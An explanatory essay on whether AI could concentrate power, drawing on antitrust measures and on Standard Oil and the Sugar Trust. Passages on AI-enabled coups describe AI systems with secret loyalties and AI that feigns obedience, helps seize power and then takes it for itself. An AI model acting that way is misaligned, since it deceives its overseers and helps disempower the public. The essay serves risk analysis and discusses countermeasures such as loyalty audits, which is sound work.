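# What the history of industrial and political power suggests about concentration of power through AI

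## What concentration and power mean, and how history can test claims about them

Concentration of power through AI is the possibility that advanced AI will leave a very small number of people in control of most economic and political decisions. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study it as a risk. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme power concentration" for its most severe form, in which a single actor or small group disempowers most people in a way that nobody can contest or reverse. Nobody has yet done this with AI, so evidence has to come partly from earlier cases, such as the German cartels, Standard Oil, which held about 90% of the American petroleum industry by the end of the 1870s, and the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India.

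Comparisons of this kind are already common in the debate over technology companies. In *The Problem of Bigness*, the economic historian Lamoreaux (2019) traces the alarm about Google and Amazon to the alarm about Standard Oil, and finds that Americans have always feared large firms for political reasons as well as for their prices. The two fears are easy to confuse. A firm may have nearly all the sales in its market and still be unable to raise its price much, and a very large firm may lose most of its disputes with the government.

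### Market concentration and market power

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales or capacity. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one firm has 90% of a market's sales and ten others have 1% each, the index is 90² + 10 × 1², or 8,110. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a single firm with the whole market gives the maximum, 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the ten small firms in the first market make a tenth of the sales but contribute only 10 of the 8,110 points. A cruder measure, the combined share of the four largest firms, ranks the market with four equal firms as more concentrated than the first, at 100% compared with 93%.

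The index gives about the same score, 2,500, to a market split among four equal firms and to one where a single firm has half the sales and hundreds of tiny rivals share the rest, even though only the second market has a leader. The score also depends on where one draws the market's boundary, since a firm with most of the cane sugar trade has a smaller share of all sweeteners.

The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the thresholds that American merger authorities apply. They generally consider a market above 1,800 points highly concentrated, and presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market is likely to increase market power. If two of the four equal firms merged, the index would rise from 2,500 to 3,750. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 2,500, so a market of four equal firms fell just short of it, though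 it is well above today's threshold. The current thresholds come from the 2023 guidelines, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still cites in its review of the third quarter of 2026. They mark where officials start to worry, and no economic principle sets them at a particular number.

The economist Albert Hirschman first proposed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, in square-root form, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how states use trade as an instrument of power. Orris Herfindahl's name became attached to the index by mistake. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) reprints a 1961 remark in which Gideon Rosenbluth, who also studied concentration, admitted with some embarrassment that his own paper was probably the source of the error.

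Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above the competitive level without losing so many sales that it does not pay. Abba Lerner proposed the standard measure in 1934, when he was still a graduate student:

L = (P − MC) / P

Here P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The economist Hall gives two reference points for the index. It is zero for a firm that must take the market price as given, and 1/ε for a firm that maximises its profit, where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%.

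An elasticity of 2 therefore means an index of 0.5 and a price twice the marginal cost. The American government presented these figures for Kodak film in a 1995 case, as Elzinga and Mills recount in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*. The court declined to infer market power from them, because Kodak had enormous expenses that were not included in its short-run marginal cost. The same difficulty arises with software and medicines, which are expensive to develop but cost almost nothing to copy. A firm in such an industry would go bankrupt if it priced at marginal cost, so a high index may reflect little more than the need to recover fixed costs.

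American sugar refining is a cleaner case. The Sugar Trust, later the American Sugar Refining Company, began in 1887 as a combination of 18 firms with 80% of the industry's capacity. Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, could measure its marginal cost directly because the process was simple. Making 100 pounds of refined sugar took 107.5 pounds of raw sugar plus about 26 cents for wages, fuel, packaging and other expenses. Raw sugar averaged $3.30 per hundred pounds between 1890 and 1914, which puts marginal cost at 0.26 + 1.075 × 3.30, or $3.81. The refined price averaged $4.03, so the Lerner index was (4.03 − 3.81) / 4.03, a little over 0.05. Even in 1892, when the company held 91% of the market and the HHI must have exceeded 8,200, the index was only 0.11.

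That figure is low partly because the formula measures the margin against the full refined price, nearly nine-tenths of which was the cost of raw sugar. Refiners kept 48 cents after paying for the raw sugar, and about 22 of those cents were above marginal cost, a large margin for the refining business alone. Prices were still far below what a monopolist could have charged. Assuming a straight-line demand curve, Genesove and Mullin estimate the monopoly price at $4.80 for most of the year and $5.90 in the summer canning season, while the actual averages were $3.99 and $4.14. They think the threat of new refineries and foreign imports held the price down.

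A low margin also doesn't always mean healthy competition. In 1899 the index was slightly negative because the company was fighting two new entrants. Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, concluded that the industry's price wars were predatory, and that their clearest effect was to make it cheaper to buy entrants and small rivals later. Someone who saw only the 1899 figure would think the dominant firm had no market power.

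Market power without concentration is more common. In a city of a thousand restaurants, one with loyal customers can charge well above marginal cost because no other serves quite the same meal. The whole difference may go to rent. Lerner accepted that a firm could have this kind of power and make no profit from it.

### Size, political influence and control of a government

Firm size is an absolute quantity, measured in sales, assets or staff, while concentration is a share. If a small river has only one ferry, the market for crossings has an HHI of 10,000, though the ferry has perhaps four employees. A grocery chain with 100,000 staff may hold a twentieth of its market. Rosenbluth's paper, *Measures of Concentration*, covered only concentration within markets. It left out what economists then called over-all concentration, which indicates how much of the economy is closed to small business.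 People who worry about who governs are often concerned with over-all concentration, which the HHI of a single market does not measure.

Stead and Hobbs define power in general broadly, as "the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours", including when others resist. They adapt this definition from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". That basis could be money, soldiers, charm or a monopoly. Because Weber defined power as a probability, an actor can have more or less of it.

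Weber found the concept of power too broad for most purposes and added a narrower one, imperative control, which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. His examples help distinguish economic from political power. A monopolist who dictates terms to his customers has power over them, but that alone does not give him imperative control. The same is true of a big bank that forces other banks into a cartel, unless its managers can also give those banks orders and expect obedience regardless of what the orders are. Weber conceded that the transition is gradual, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery.

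Political influence is the ability to change a government's decisions without controlling the government. Control means that officials, police and soldiers routinely carry out the controller's orders. Influence does not require concentration. Farmers in many rich countries compete with thousands of others, yet they have won tariffs and subsidies for generations. Even a very large company can fail to influence a government. Lamoreaux recounts that a political ally of Standard Oil warned Ohio's attorney general that a suit against the company would damage his career, but the attorney general went ahead and won in 1892. Control does not require a market. One of Weber's examples is a Bedouin chief who sells nothing, but whose followers make the caravans that pass his stronghold pay him.

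An argument that market share leads to political control therefore involves several steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

### Forms of industrial grouping

Firms that want to stop competing can combine more or less tightly. In a pool, the loosest form, they remain separate and agree to share out traffic, output or revenue. Members can cheat, and outsiders can profit by underselling them. John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil's president, dismissed such agreements as "ropes of sand" after an oil refiners' pool collapsed in 1872. A cartel is an agreement among independent firms to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. Strictly speaking, a pool is one kind of cartel, but people usually keep the word "cartel" for more formal arrangements. Some of these have had a joint sales office and fines for members who exceeded their quotas.

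A trust, in the original sense, took control away from the member firms by having their shareholders hand their shares to one board of trustees, who voted them all. Americans soon called any very large combination a trust, whatever its legal form. A holding company gets the same control without trustees by owning the other companies' shares. Ohio, like most states at the time, prohibited corporations from doing this. New Jersey liberalised its law, and Standard Oil reorganised there after the Ohio court ordered it out of its trust. In a merger, the member companies combine into one. The practical difference between a trust and a merger can be small. The Sugar Trust, for example, cut its members' 20 plants to 10 while it was still a trust.

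The business group fits less neatly at the tight end of this scale. A business group, such as a Japanese zaibatsu or a South Korean chaebol, consists of legally separate firms in several industries under common control, often by a family. Control may be as tight as in a merged company, but it spreads across markets. A group with 15% of each of twenty markets adds only 225 points to each market's HHI, so all twenty could still be classed as competitive.

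The law affects whether firms collude or merge. In its 1911 decisions against Standard Oil and American Tobacco, the United States Supreme Court treated price-fixing agreements as illegal in themselves. It condemned a tight combination, such as a merger, only where the government could show a purpose of restraining trade, and Lamoreaux stresses that the court looked for conduct that drove rivals out. This gave American firms a reason to merge rather than collude. A country may therefore have few cartels more because of its laws than because its firms prefer to compete.

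### What a historical case can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism is possible. A trading company has raised an army and governed provinces, so we know that companies can do this. But we cannot tell how often it happens from a collection of only those cases that ended badly.

A history that covers only dictatorships can't show whether countries with concentrated heavy industry were more likely to become dictatorships, because that also depends on how many of the other countries had concentrated industry. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 10 countries out of 100 became dictatorships and that 8 of those 10 had concentrated heavy industry. If 72 of the other 90 had it too, dictatorship followed in 8 of the 80 countries with concentrated industry and 2 of the 20 without it, which is 10% in both groups. If only 12 of the other 90 had it, the rates are 8 in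 20 and 2 in 80, or 40% and 2.5%.

Stead and Hobbs propose historical case studies as one way to assess how likely various AI risks are. Such studies can show likelihood only if researchers choose cases without regard to how they ended. Researchers can also underestimate the risks, because much of what historians know about corporate influence comes from lawsuits and official inquiries, which took place because somebody fought back. Companies that gained influence quietly left fewer records.

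Three checks help against misreading a case. One is to ask what would have happened otherwise. The price of refined sugar rose by 16% after the Sugar Trust formed, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the trust's effect from that of everything else that changed in those months. Genesove and Mullin did much better by calculating the price that a monopolist would have charged, though their answer depended on the assumed shape of the demand curve. They tried four shapes, and the data could not show which was right. Outside the canning season, these imply average monopoly prices from $4.80 to about $7.50. The actual price was well below all of them, so the trust charged less than a monopolist would have, but we don't know how much less. Political outcomes have no demand curve to estimate, so it is even harder to say what would have happened otherwise.

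Comparing similar cases that ended differently also helps to test such claims. For example, if other countries with similarly concentrated industry stayed democratic, then concentration alone was not enough to cause Germany's dictatorship. These comparisons are always imperfect, because there are few countries and they differ in many ways at once.

Finally, the conditions that produced an outcome may no longer hold. Sugar margins stayed low in an industry where every refiner used the same process and one efficient plant could supply about 9% of demand in the slowest season. The sugar case gives little reason to expect low margins where a newcomer needs far more capital or cannot learn the method. In politics, Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on generals, security services and senior officials, and argue that loyal AI systems could take their place. If they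 are right, the many rulers who fell when their helpers deserted them are weak evidence about a ruler who could replace those helpers with AI.

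## The argument that AI could concentrate power more than any earlier technology

The printing press moved power from the church to city merchants, and factory machinery moved it from landowners to industrialists. Rose Hadshar gives both examples in *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours' profile of the risk for people choosing a career. She expects AI to go further because it could automate many kinds of work at once. When earlier machines took over a task, people moved on to work the machines couldn't do. AI companies are trying to build systems that do most or all tasks better and more cheaply than people. If they succeed, she argues, the few who control the best systems could end up making all the important decisions about the future.

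Nobody knows when that might happen. Hadshar cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance of the full automation of human labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, by 2116.

The argument has five premises:

1. One or a few actors gain a capability lead, so that their AI systems are well ahead of everyone else's, and they keep it.
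2. They turn the lead into wealth and political influence.
3. They become able to take over the institutions that check them, or to ignore those institutions.
4. AI workers replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation power has always required.
5. Nobody can reverse the result.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be no stronger than the weakest one. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true regardless of the others, the chance that all five are true would be only 17%. But that figure is too low, because the premises support one another. For example, a company with far better AI than its rivals would also find it easier to get rich.

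Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration requires three things: acquisition of power through AI, disempowerment of the majority, and entrenchment. A company with an enormous lead that only sells software has acquired power without disempowering anyone. A junta that uses AI-guided drones to seize a country but falls eight years later has failed to entrench itself. Their definition concerns the world's population, so a permanent dictatorship in one middle-sized country would not meet it either.

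### Getting ahead and staying ahead

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect the number of frontier developers (companies building AI systems at or near the best current performance) to shrink, partly because of cost. They cite an estimate that the largest training run, the computation that produces a new model, will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison, and industries with such costs tend towards monopoly. They also think a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons, which could give the merged project a lead of many years.

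High costs alone might leave three or four rich companies evenly matched. The argument that one company could gain a large lead depends mainly on AI that does AI research. A developer with such systems could run many copies, which would find better algorithms. Those algorithms would make the next systems more capable researchers. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. A developer that started the loop a few months before its rivals might be far ahead by the time they started theirs.

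Whether the feedback speeds up or fades depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the total research ever done more than doubles the software's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If it less than doubles the efficiency, each doubling takes longer, even with AI doing all the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this feedback and finds that it speeds up, which could produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips.

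Critics object that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections. Suppose a project needs six months of thinking and programming and four months of experiments. If AI cut the six months to almost nothing, the project would still take four months, so research would go at most about two and a half times as fast. Training each new generation of models also takes months. Forethought's researchers accept that these limits would slow progress, but they think developers could plausibly find ways around them.

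Another objection is that AI has improved by learning from ever more data, and the supply of data can't keep growing as fast. Forethought replies that better software can get the same capability from less data and computing power. These replies show only that AI research could compound, not that it will. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the dispute over computing power as heated. Hadshar herself allows that the explosion might be small or never come, in which case no developer could get a large and lasting lead from it.

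A lead also has to last. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leader could buy up more chips, lobby for rules that hold back its competitors, and keep its best systems for its own use. But ideas spread, and in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson notes that OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built R1 by copying American training techniques and improving on them. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong replied to Davidson's piece that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. That may be right, but it helps only a developer that has already automated its research and is still ahead.

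### Turning a lead into wealth and influence

Hadshar notes that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour. She suggests that if AI came to do most tasks better than people, a similar share might go to AI labour instead.

Market power determines who would receive the money. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing workers in Germany on how to build robots in German factories. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, but if several companies competed to offer the same help, the factory owners might keep most of it. So a better product leads to enormous wealth only if the company has few competitors and they are far behind. Even a very large market share may not be enough. The American Sugar Refining Company had one, but the threat of new refineries kept its margins low.

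*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) raises a broader worry about wealth. If wages shrink as a share of income, most income will go to the owners of capital and land. Ownership is already more unequal than income, and people without property could no longer catch up through hard work. This would make the rich much richer, but it would not by itself make one actor dominant, because there are many owners and they often want different things.

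Hadshar points out that governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, she expects the government would cater to those companies instead. Citizens could still vote, but she thinks events might move too fast for elections to have much effect.

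### Outgrowing the rest of the world

At the extreme, one company or country could become richer than everyone else combined. Hadshar doubts that today's institutions could then carry out any important decision it disliked. Simple arithmetic makes this look easy. Suppose an actor has 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It passes half of the total after t years, where

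0.01 × 1.5ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.03ᵗ

t = ln 99 / ln (1.5 / 1.03) ≈ 12.2

The actor has 48% of world output after 12 years and 57% after 13. Another dozen years take it to 99%. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Starting share | Actor's yearly growth | Yearly growth elsewhere | Years to pass half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3% | 12 |
| 1% | 20% | 3% | 30 |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 25 |
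| 1% | 50% | 40% | 67 |
| 25% | 50% | 3% | 3 |

Growth of 50% a year doubles output in less than two years, whereas Davidson puts the recent doubling time for national economies at about 30 years. Davidson also concedes that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up much. The calculation also assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts for 12 years, that the actor can get everything it needs, that nobody copies its methods, and that no government stops it. Its most important assumption, that a small actor grows far faster than everyone else, is unexplained.

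One possible reason is that growth itself might accelerate. If owners can spend output on more AI workers and robots, which then produce more output, the growth rate rises over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy of size e^(t²) and a leader that is one period further along the same curve. The leader is larger by a factor of

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. With ordinary exponential growth the factor would never change.

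Davidson uses a different curve, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), on which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. This puts an actor with 1% of world output at a disadvantage. If the other 99% traded freely, they would behave as one economy, with a growth rate 99 times the small actor's. Davidson concludes that an actor would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, but he thinks it could plausibly pass half by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%.

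Even then the leader would have to stop others from copying it. Davidson expects most of the new manufacturing to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. To prevent copying, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, which would reduce the country's income somewhat. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort. He thinks that effort might come from an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had already seized power in a coup. He leaves aside the possibility that other countries would attack first.

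A single company would have a harder time. Davidson supposes that it holds a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest within nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. He originally thought such speed unlikely because he had estimated a doubling time of about a year. He later added that it seemed more plausible if one starts counting after an intelligence explosion in software, but he still calls the whole scenario unlikely.

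### Seizing institutions without human helpers

Hadshar describes three routes to extreme concentration of power. One is economic forces, which could make some actors too rich for governments to control. Another is power grabs, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. The third is epistemic interference, which damages people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Each could help the others. For example, someone who had seized a government could more easily control what people read. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most.

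Power grabs are difficult today because they need many people. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Large undertakings of every kind have needed willing workers, from the 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project at its peak to the 1.5 million who run Amazon. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer have to persuade those people.

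The coups report identifies three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, which means that AI systems openly obey one leader or a small group. A president might make the reasonable-sounding demand that military systems obey him as commander-in-chief, but they would then obey his illegal orders too. Designers would have to decide in advance what a system does when a president and a court disagree about the law, and in a war they might have little time to get this right.

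An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to create one, because they control how the company develops its systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and detection methods will improve too. The danger is greatest if the company has much better AI than its inspectors, or gives them too little access.

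Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful systems. A company might reasonably keep dangerous capabilities from the public, and later from most of its own staff, while its chief executive still had full use of them. Exclusive access could be dangerous even if governments and armies used little AI. But systems with open or secret loyalties could support a coup only after powerful institutions had adopted them widely, so officials would have a chance to test or refuse them. All three risk factors require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when the report appeared.

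Epistemic interference would make any of this harder to resist. AI companies might conceal what their systems can do, and people who rely on AI for advice might get answers that subtly favour the company that built it. Hadshar calls this the least studied of her three routes and doubts that it could produce extreme concentration without the other two.

### Why the result might last

Dictators fall when their supporters desert them, when their subjects revolt, when foreign rivals defeat them, or when they die. The argument that AI could make a regime permanent is that it could remove every one of these causes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that after a coup the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. Strikes would have little effect if machines did the work, and an uprising would face an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy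 of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep restoring it, so that it stayed loyal even after the founder's death. Stead and Hobbs add that a society might come to depend so heavily on the regime's AI systems that it could not function without them.

Foreign rivals would matter less if one power had a self-reinforcing lead. That power could also seize resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson thinks a country that claimed much of the rest while it was ahead could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

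This reasoning depends on AI doing what its owner wants. The coups report warns that AI systems that only pretended to be obedient might help someone seize power and then take it for themselves. Permanent rule by a few people therefore requires a reliable way to make very capable AI loyal. The less likely this seems, the less likely permanent human rule is, though rule by the AI systems would not be much better.

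### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

Most people could also lose their influence without a coup or a leading company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff armies and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this need matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

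Proponents of this argument expect competition to remove people's influence step by step. A firm that replaces staff with AI can undersell one that doesn't, and a state that automates its army puts pressure on its neighbours to do the same. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so businesses pay less attention to what they want. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to voters. In the milder version, people remain comfortable or even grow richer while losing influence. In the worst version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

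This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it and without any developer having a capability lead. Ten equally capable AI companies competing fiercely might bring it about faster than one. Breaking up a dominant developer would make a deliberate seizure of power harder, but it could speed up the drift toward this outcome. Power might also end up with AI systems instead of people, which Hadshar treats as a separate but overlapping problem.

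The evidence for this account is thinner than the evidence that firms adopt profitable technology. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. They take this as a sign of how much the economy still depends on people, though a sceptic could argue that new technology creates about as much work as it destroys. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may come to do nearly all mental work, leaving displaced workers no other jobs to move into. This requires AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption that such accounts share.

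### Whether institutions would adapt

Democracies have taxed, regulated and broken up powerful companies before, and they might do so again. Hadshar takes this objection seriously, because voters, journalists, civil society groups and most of today's powerful people would lose from extreme concentration and so have strong reasons to resist it. If they could see what was happening, ordinary politics might be enough to share out the gains from automation and prevent abuses.

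Her main doubt is whether they would have time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technical change packed into ten years, with people thinking no faster than they do now. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached. Legislatures and courts move more slowly than the negotiators did.

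This reply depends on the forecast of very rapid progress, which itself depends largely on AI research compounding. If chips or experiments limit the pace of research, a leader gains a smaller advantage and institutions have more time to respond. The objections to the first and third premises therefore tend to succeed or fail together.

Kulveit and colleagues have a reply that doesn't depend on speed. Business can influence the state that people hope will restrain it, and the state can influence public opinion in the same way. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also backfire by moving the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would be better off, but they would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. The payment would be much safer if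 voters could defend it at elections than if a ruler could cancel it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to very low levels if work on them starts early enough. They want companies to let outsiders audit AI systems for secret loyalties, and armies to buy AI systems from several independent suppliers. Powerful people have reason to support such rules because none of them can be sure of winning.

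### Whether concentration could reduce other risks

Some concentration of power might make AI safer. A company with no rivals could spend longer on safety tests. If only one actor had the most dangerous systems, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons. War between great powers would no longer be possible if one country held all the power.

Hadshar answers that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce the same risks without handing control to a few people. She also distinguishes a world in which power is already concentrated from the struggle to get there. The promised calm would come only after that struggle, which would be the most dangerous period because governments and companies that believe the winner will take everything have more reason to cut corners on safety and to attack one another.

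Some measures help with both problems. An audit that looks for hidden aims in an AI system can reveal a secret loyalty that a company built in, as well as a goal that the system acquired by accident. Other measures involve a trade-off. Wider access to advanced AI would prevent one group from getting far ahead, but Hadshar accepts that it would raise the risk of misuse unless developers can build good enough safeguards into the models. Stricter government control of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Hadshar doesn't claim to know whether concentration of power would, on balance, increase or reduce the other risks from AI.

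## How dominant firms arose and what they did to prices

The first premise of the argument about AI is that one or a few actors get well ahead and stay there. Standard Oil got ahead during the 1870s, when its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90%, according to Lamoreaux. Over the same decade, the price of refined oil, used in lamps, fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10, much faster than prices in general. Adjusted for inflation, it then stayed roughly flat into the twentieth century. The company's defenders have cited the cheap oil ever since, while its critics cite what happened to the other refiners.

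### What a falling price can show

A monopolist's prices alone don't show whether it overcharged. They have to be compared with the prices competition would have produced with the same raw materials and technology. Suppose a monopolist's price for refined oil falls from 25 cents a gallon to 10. If competing refiners would have charged 8 cents, buyers are paying 2 cents too much per gallon, even though the price has fallen. If competing refiners would have been smaller and less efficient and had to charge 12 cents, the monopoly is saving buyers 2 cents per gallon.

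Much of the fall in refined oil prices in the 1870s came from outside refining. Producers were pumping far more crude, and people at the time thought this was why refined oil got cheaper. The margin between crude and refined prices is therefore more informative, because it has to cover the refiner's costs and profit. Lamoreaux reports that this margin fell by about half during the 1870s and was flat afterwards. As an invented example, suppose the crude in a gallon of refined oil cost 15 cents at first and 5 cents later, while the margin halved from 10 cents to 5. Buyers would then have saved 15 cents a gallon, of which only 5 came from refining.

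Even a halved margin doesn't prove that Standard's dominance was harmless. In the early 1870s many refiners competed hard on price, and newcomers accounted for most of the industry's growth, so the margin might have fallen as far without a dominant firm.

The flat margin of later years looks worse for Standard. Langlois (2018), in *Hunting the Big Five*, opposes the current antitrust campaign against large technology companies and counts Standard among the efficient firms that earlier campaigns attacked. He reports that in the three years after 1882 it consolidated 53 refineries into 21 and cut the average cost of refining from 1.5 cents to 0.5 cents. He gives these costs per barrel but almost certainly means per gallon, since a barrel of refined oil sold for several dollars. Langlois also writes that Standard turned its efficiencies into lower prices, but if its costs fell by a cent a gallon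 while the margin stayed the same, it kept the cent. Close competitors would normally have forced it to pass on most of the saving.

### The railroads and the South Improvement Company

Standard Oil had no obvious protection from competition at the start. Its technology was no better than its rivals', it did not control crude oil, and a refinery could be fully efficient at well below Standard's capacity. It had no way to stop the other refiners from competing, and their attempts at agreement kept collapsing.

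The railroads' fixed costs were too high for them to survive by charging marginal cost, so those serving the same route had good reason to agree on rates. But each could win freight from the others by secretly offering a discount, and their agreements failed too.

In the winter of 1871–72 the Pennsylvania, Erie and New York Central railroads tried to solve this by recruiting refiners as enforcers. Selected refiners in Cleveland, Pittsburgh and other centres would join the South Improvement Company, which would divide the oil traffic among the railroads. Its contract with the Pennsylvania, signed on 18 January 1872, allotted 45% of the eastbound oil to that railroad and 27.5% to each of the other two (House of Representatives, *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts*, 1888). With its share fixed, a railroad had little to gain by cutting its rates.

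In return the company got a rebate, which was a discount on its own freight. It also got a drawback, a payment of the same size on every barrel that anyone else shipped. For a Cleveland refiner who brought in crude oil and sent refined oil to New York, the contract set these rates per barrel:

| | Member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil to Cleveland | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Refined oil to New York | $1.50 | $2.00 |
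| Total freight | $1.90 | $2.80 |
| Drawback to the company on each outsider's barrel | | $0.90 |

For simplicity, the totals assume that a barrel of crude makes a barrel of refined oil. The gap of 90 cents is 2 cents a gallon, more than the whole cost of refining that Langlois gives for 1882, so an outsider could not have closed it by running a better refinery. The drawbacks would have widened the gap. If members and outsiders shipped equal amounts, members would collect 90 cents for each barrel they shipped themselves, cutting their freight to $1.00 a barrel.

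A hypothetical example shows why this would make refiners sell. A refiner ships 20,000 barrels a year and would earn 50 cents a barrel, or $10,000, if he paid the members' rates. At the outsiders' rates he loses 40 cents a barrel, or $8,000 a year. He can't raise his price, because the members sell the same product. His refinery is now worth only the resale value of its parts to him, but a member could run it and make $10,000 a year. A member can therefore offer much less than the plant was worth before the scheme, and the owner will do better by selling than by continuing to run it.

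Under other clauses, the railroads could not charge outsiders less than the full rates without giving the company the same reduction. They had to send the company daily copies of their waybills, which named the sender, the receiver, the quantity and the rate, so the members would have known who their rivals' customers were. They also promised, as far as the law allowed, to protect the company "against loss or injury by competition" by raising or lowering rates. One clause allowed the same rebates to anyone who shipped as much oil with equal facilities, but hardly any single independent refiner could have met that condition.

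Oil producers opposed the scheme violently, and it collapsed within months without ever going into effect. In 1871 and 1872, however, Standard bought all but three or four of the 35 or 40 refineries in Cleveland. Standard later told the Supreme Court that the scheme's contract could not have forced anyone to sell because nobody had shipped any oil under it, and that some of the purchases came before the contract was signed.

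The legal scholar Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, finds this defence weak. The parties had settled the business terms by late 1871, and rumours of the deal spread before they signed it. Rockefeller mentioned the coming rebates and drawbacks when he urged rivals to sell. Firms outside a pool usually do well by underselling its members, so without this threat it is hard to see why the rivals accepted prices they considered too low.

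Once Standard controlled Cleveland, it secretly merged with refiners in other cities that had joined the scheme. It was then large enough to demand rebates on its own, which helped it buy most of the remaining independents.

### Exclusion or efficiency

Favourable freight rates are now almost universally accepted as crucial to Standard Oil's rise, according to Klein (2012), *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*. Scholars still disagree about what the railroads got in return for these rates.

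Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads were paying Standard to enforce their cartel. They argue that transport was the stage worth monopolising because it was difficult to enter. Standard moved its shipments from one railroad to another to keep each at its agreed share, and the railroads charged other refiners more. This let Standard sell refined oil at a monopoly price and buy crude at a monopsony price, the low price that a dominant buyer can impose on sellers. But Granitz and Klein conclude that Standard had no independent market power in refining, because it lost its power over prices whenever the railroads' cartel broke down.

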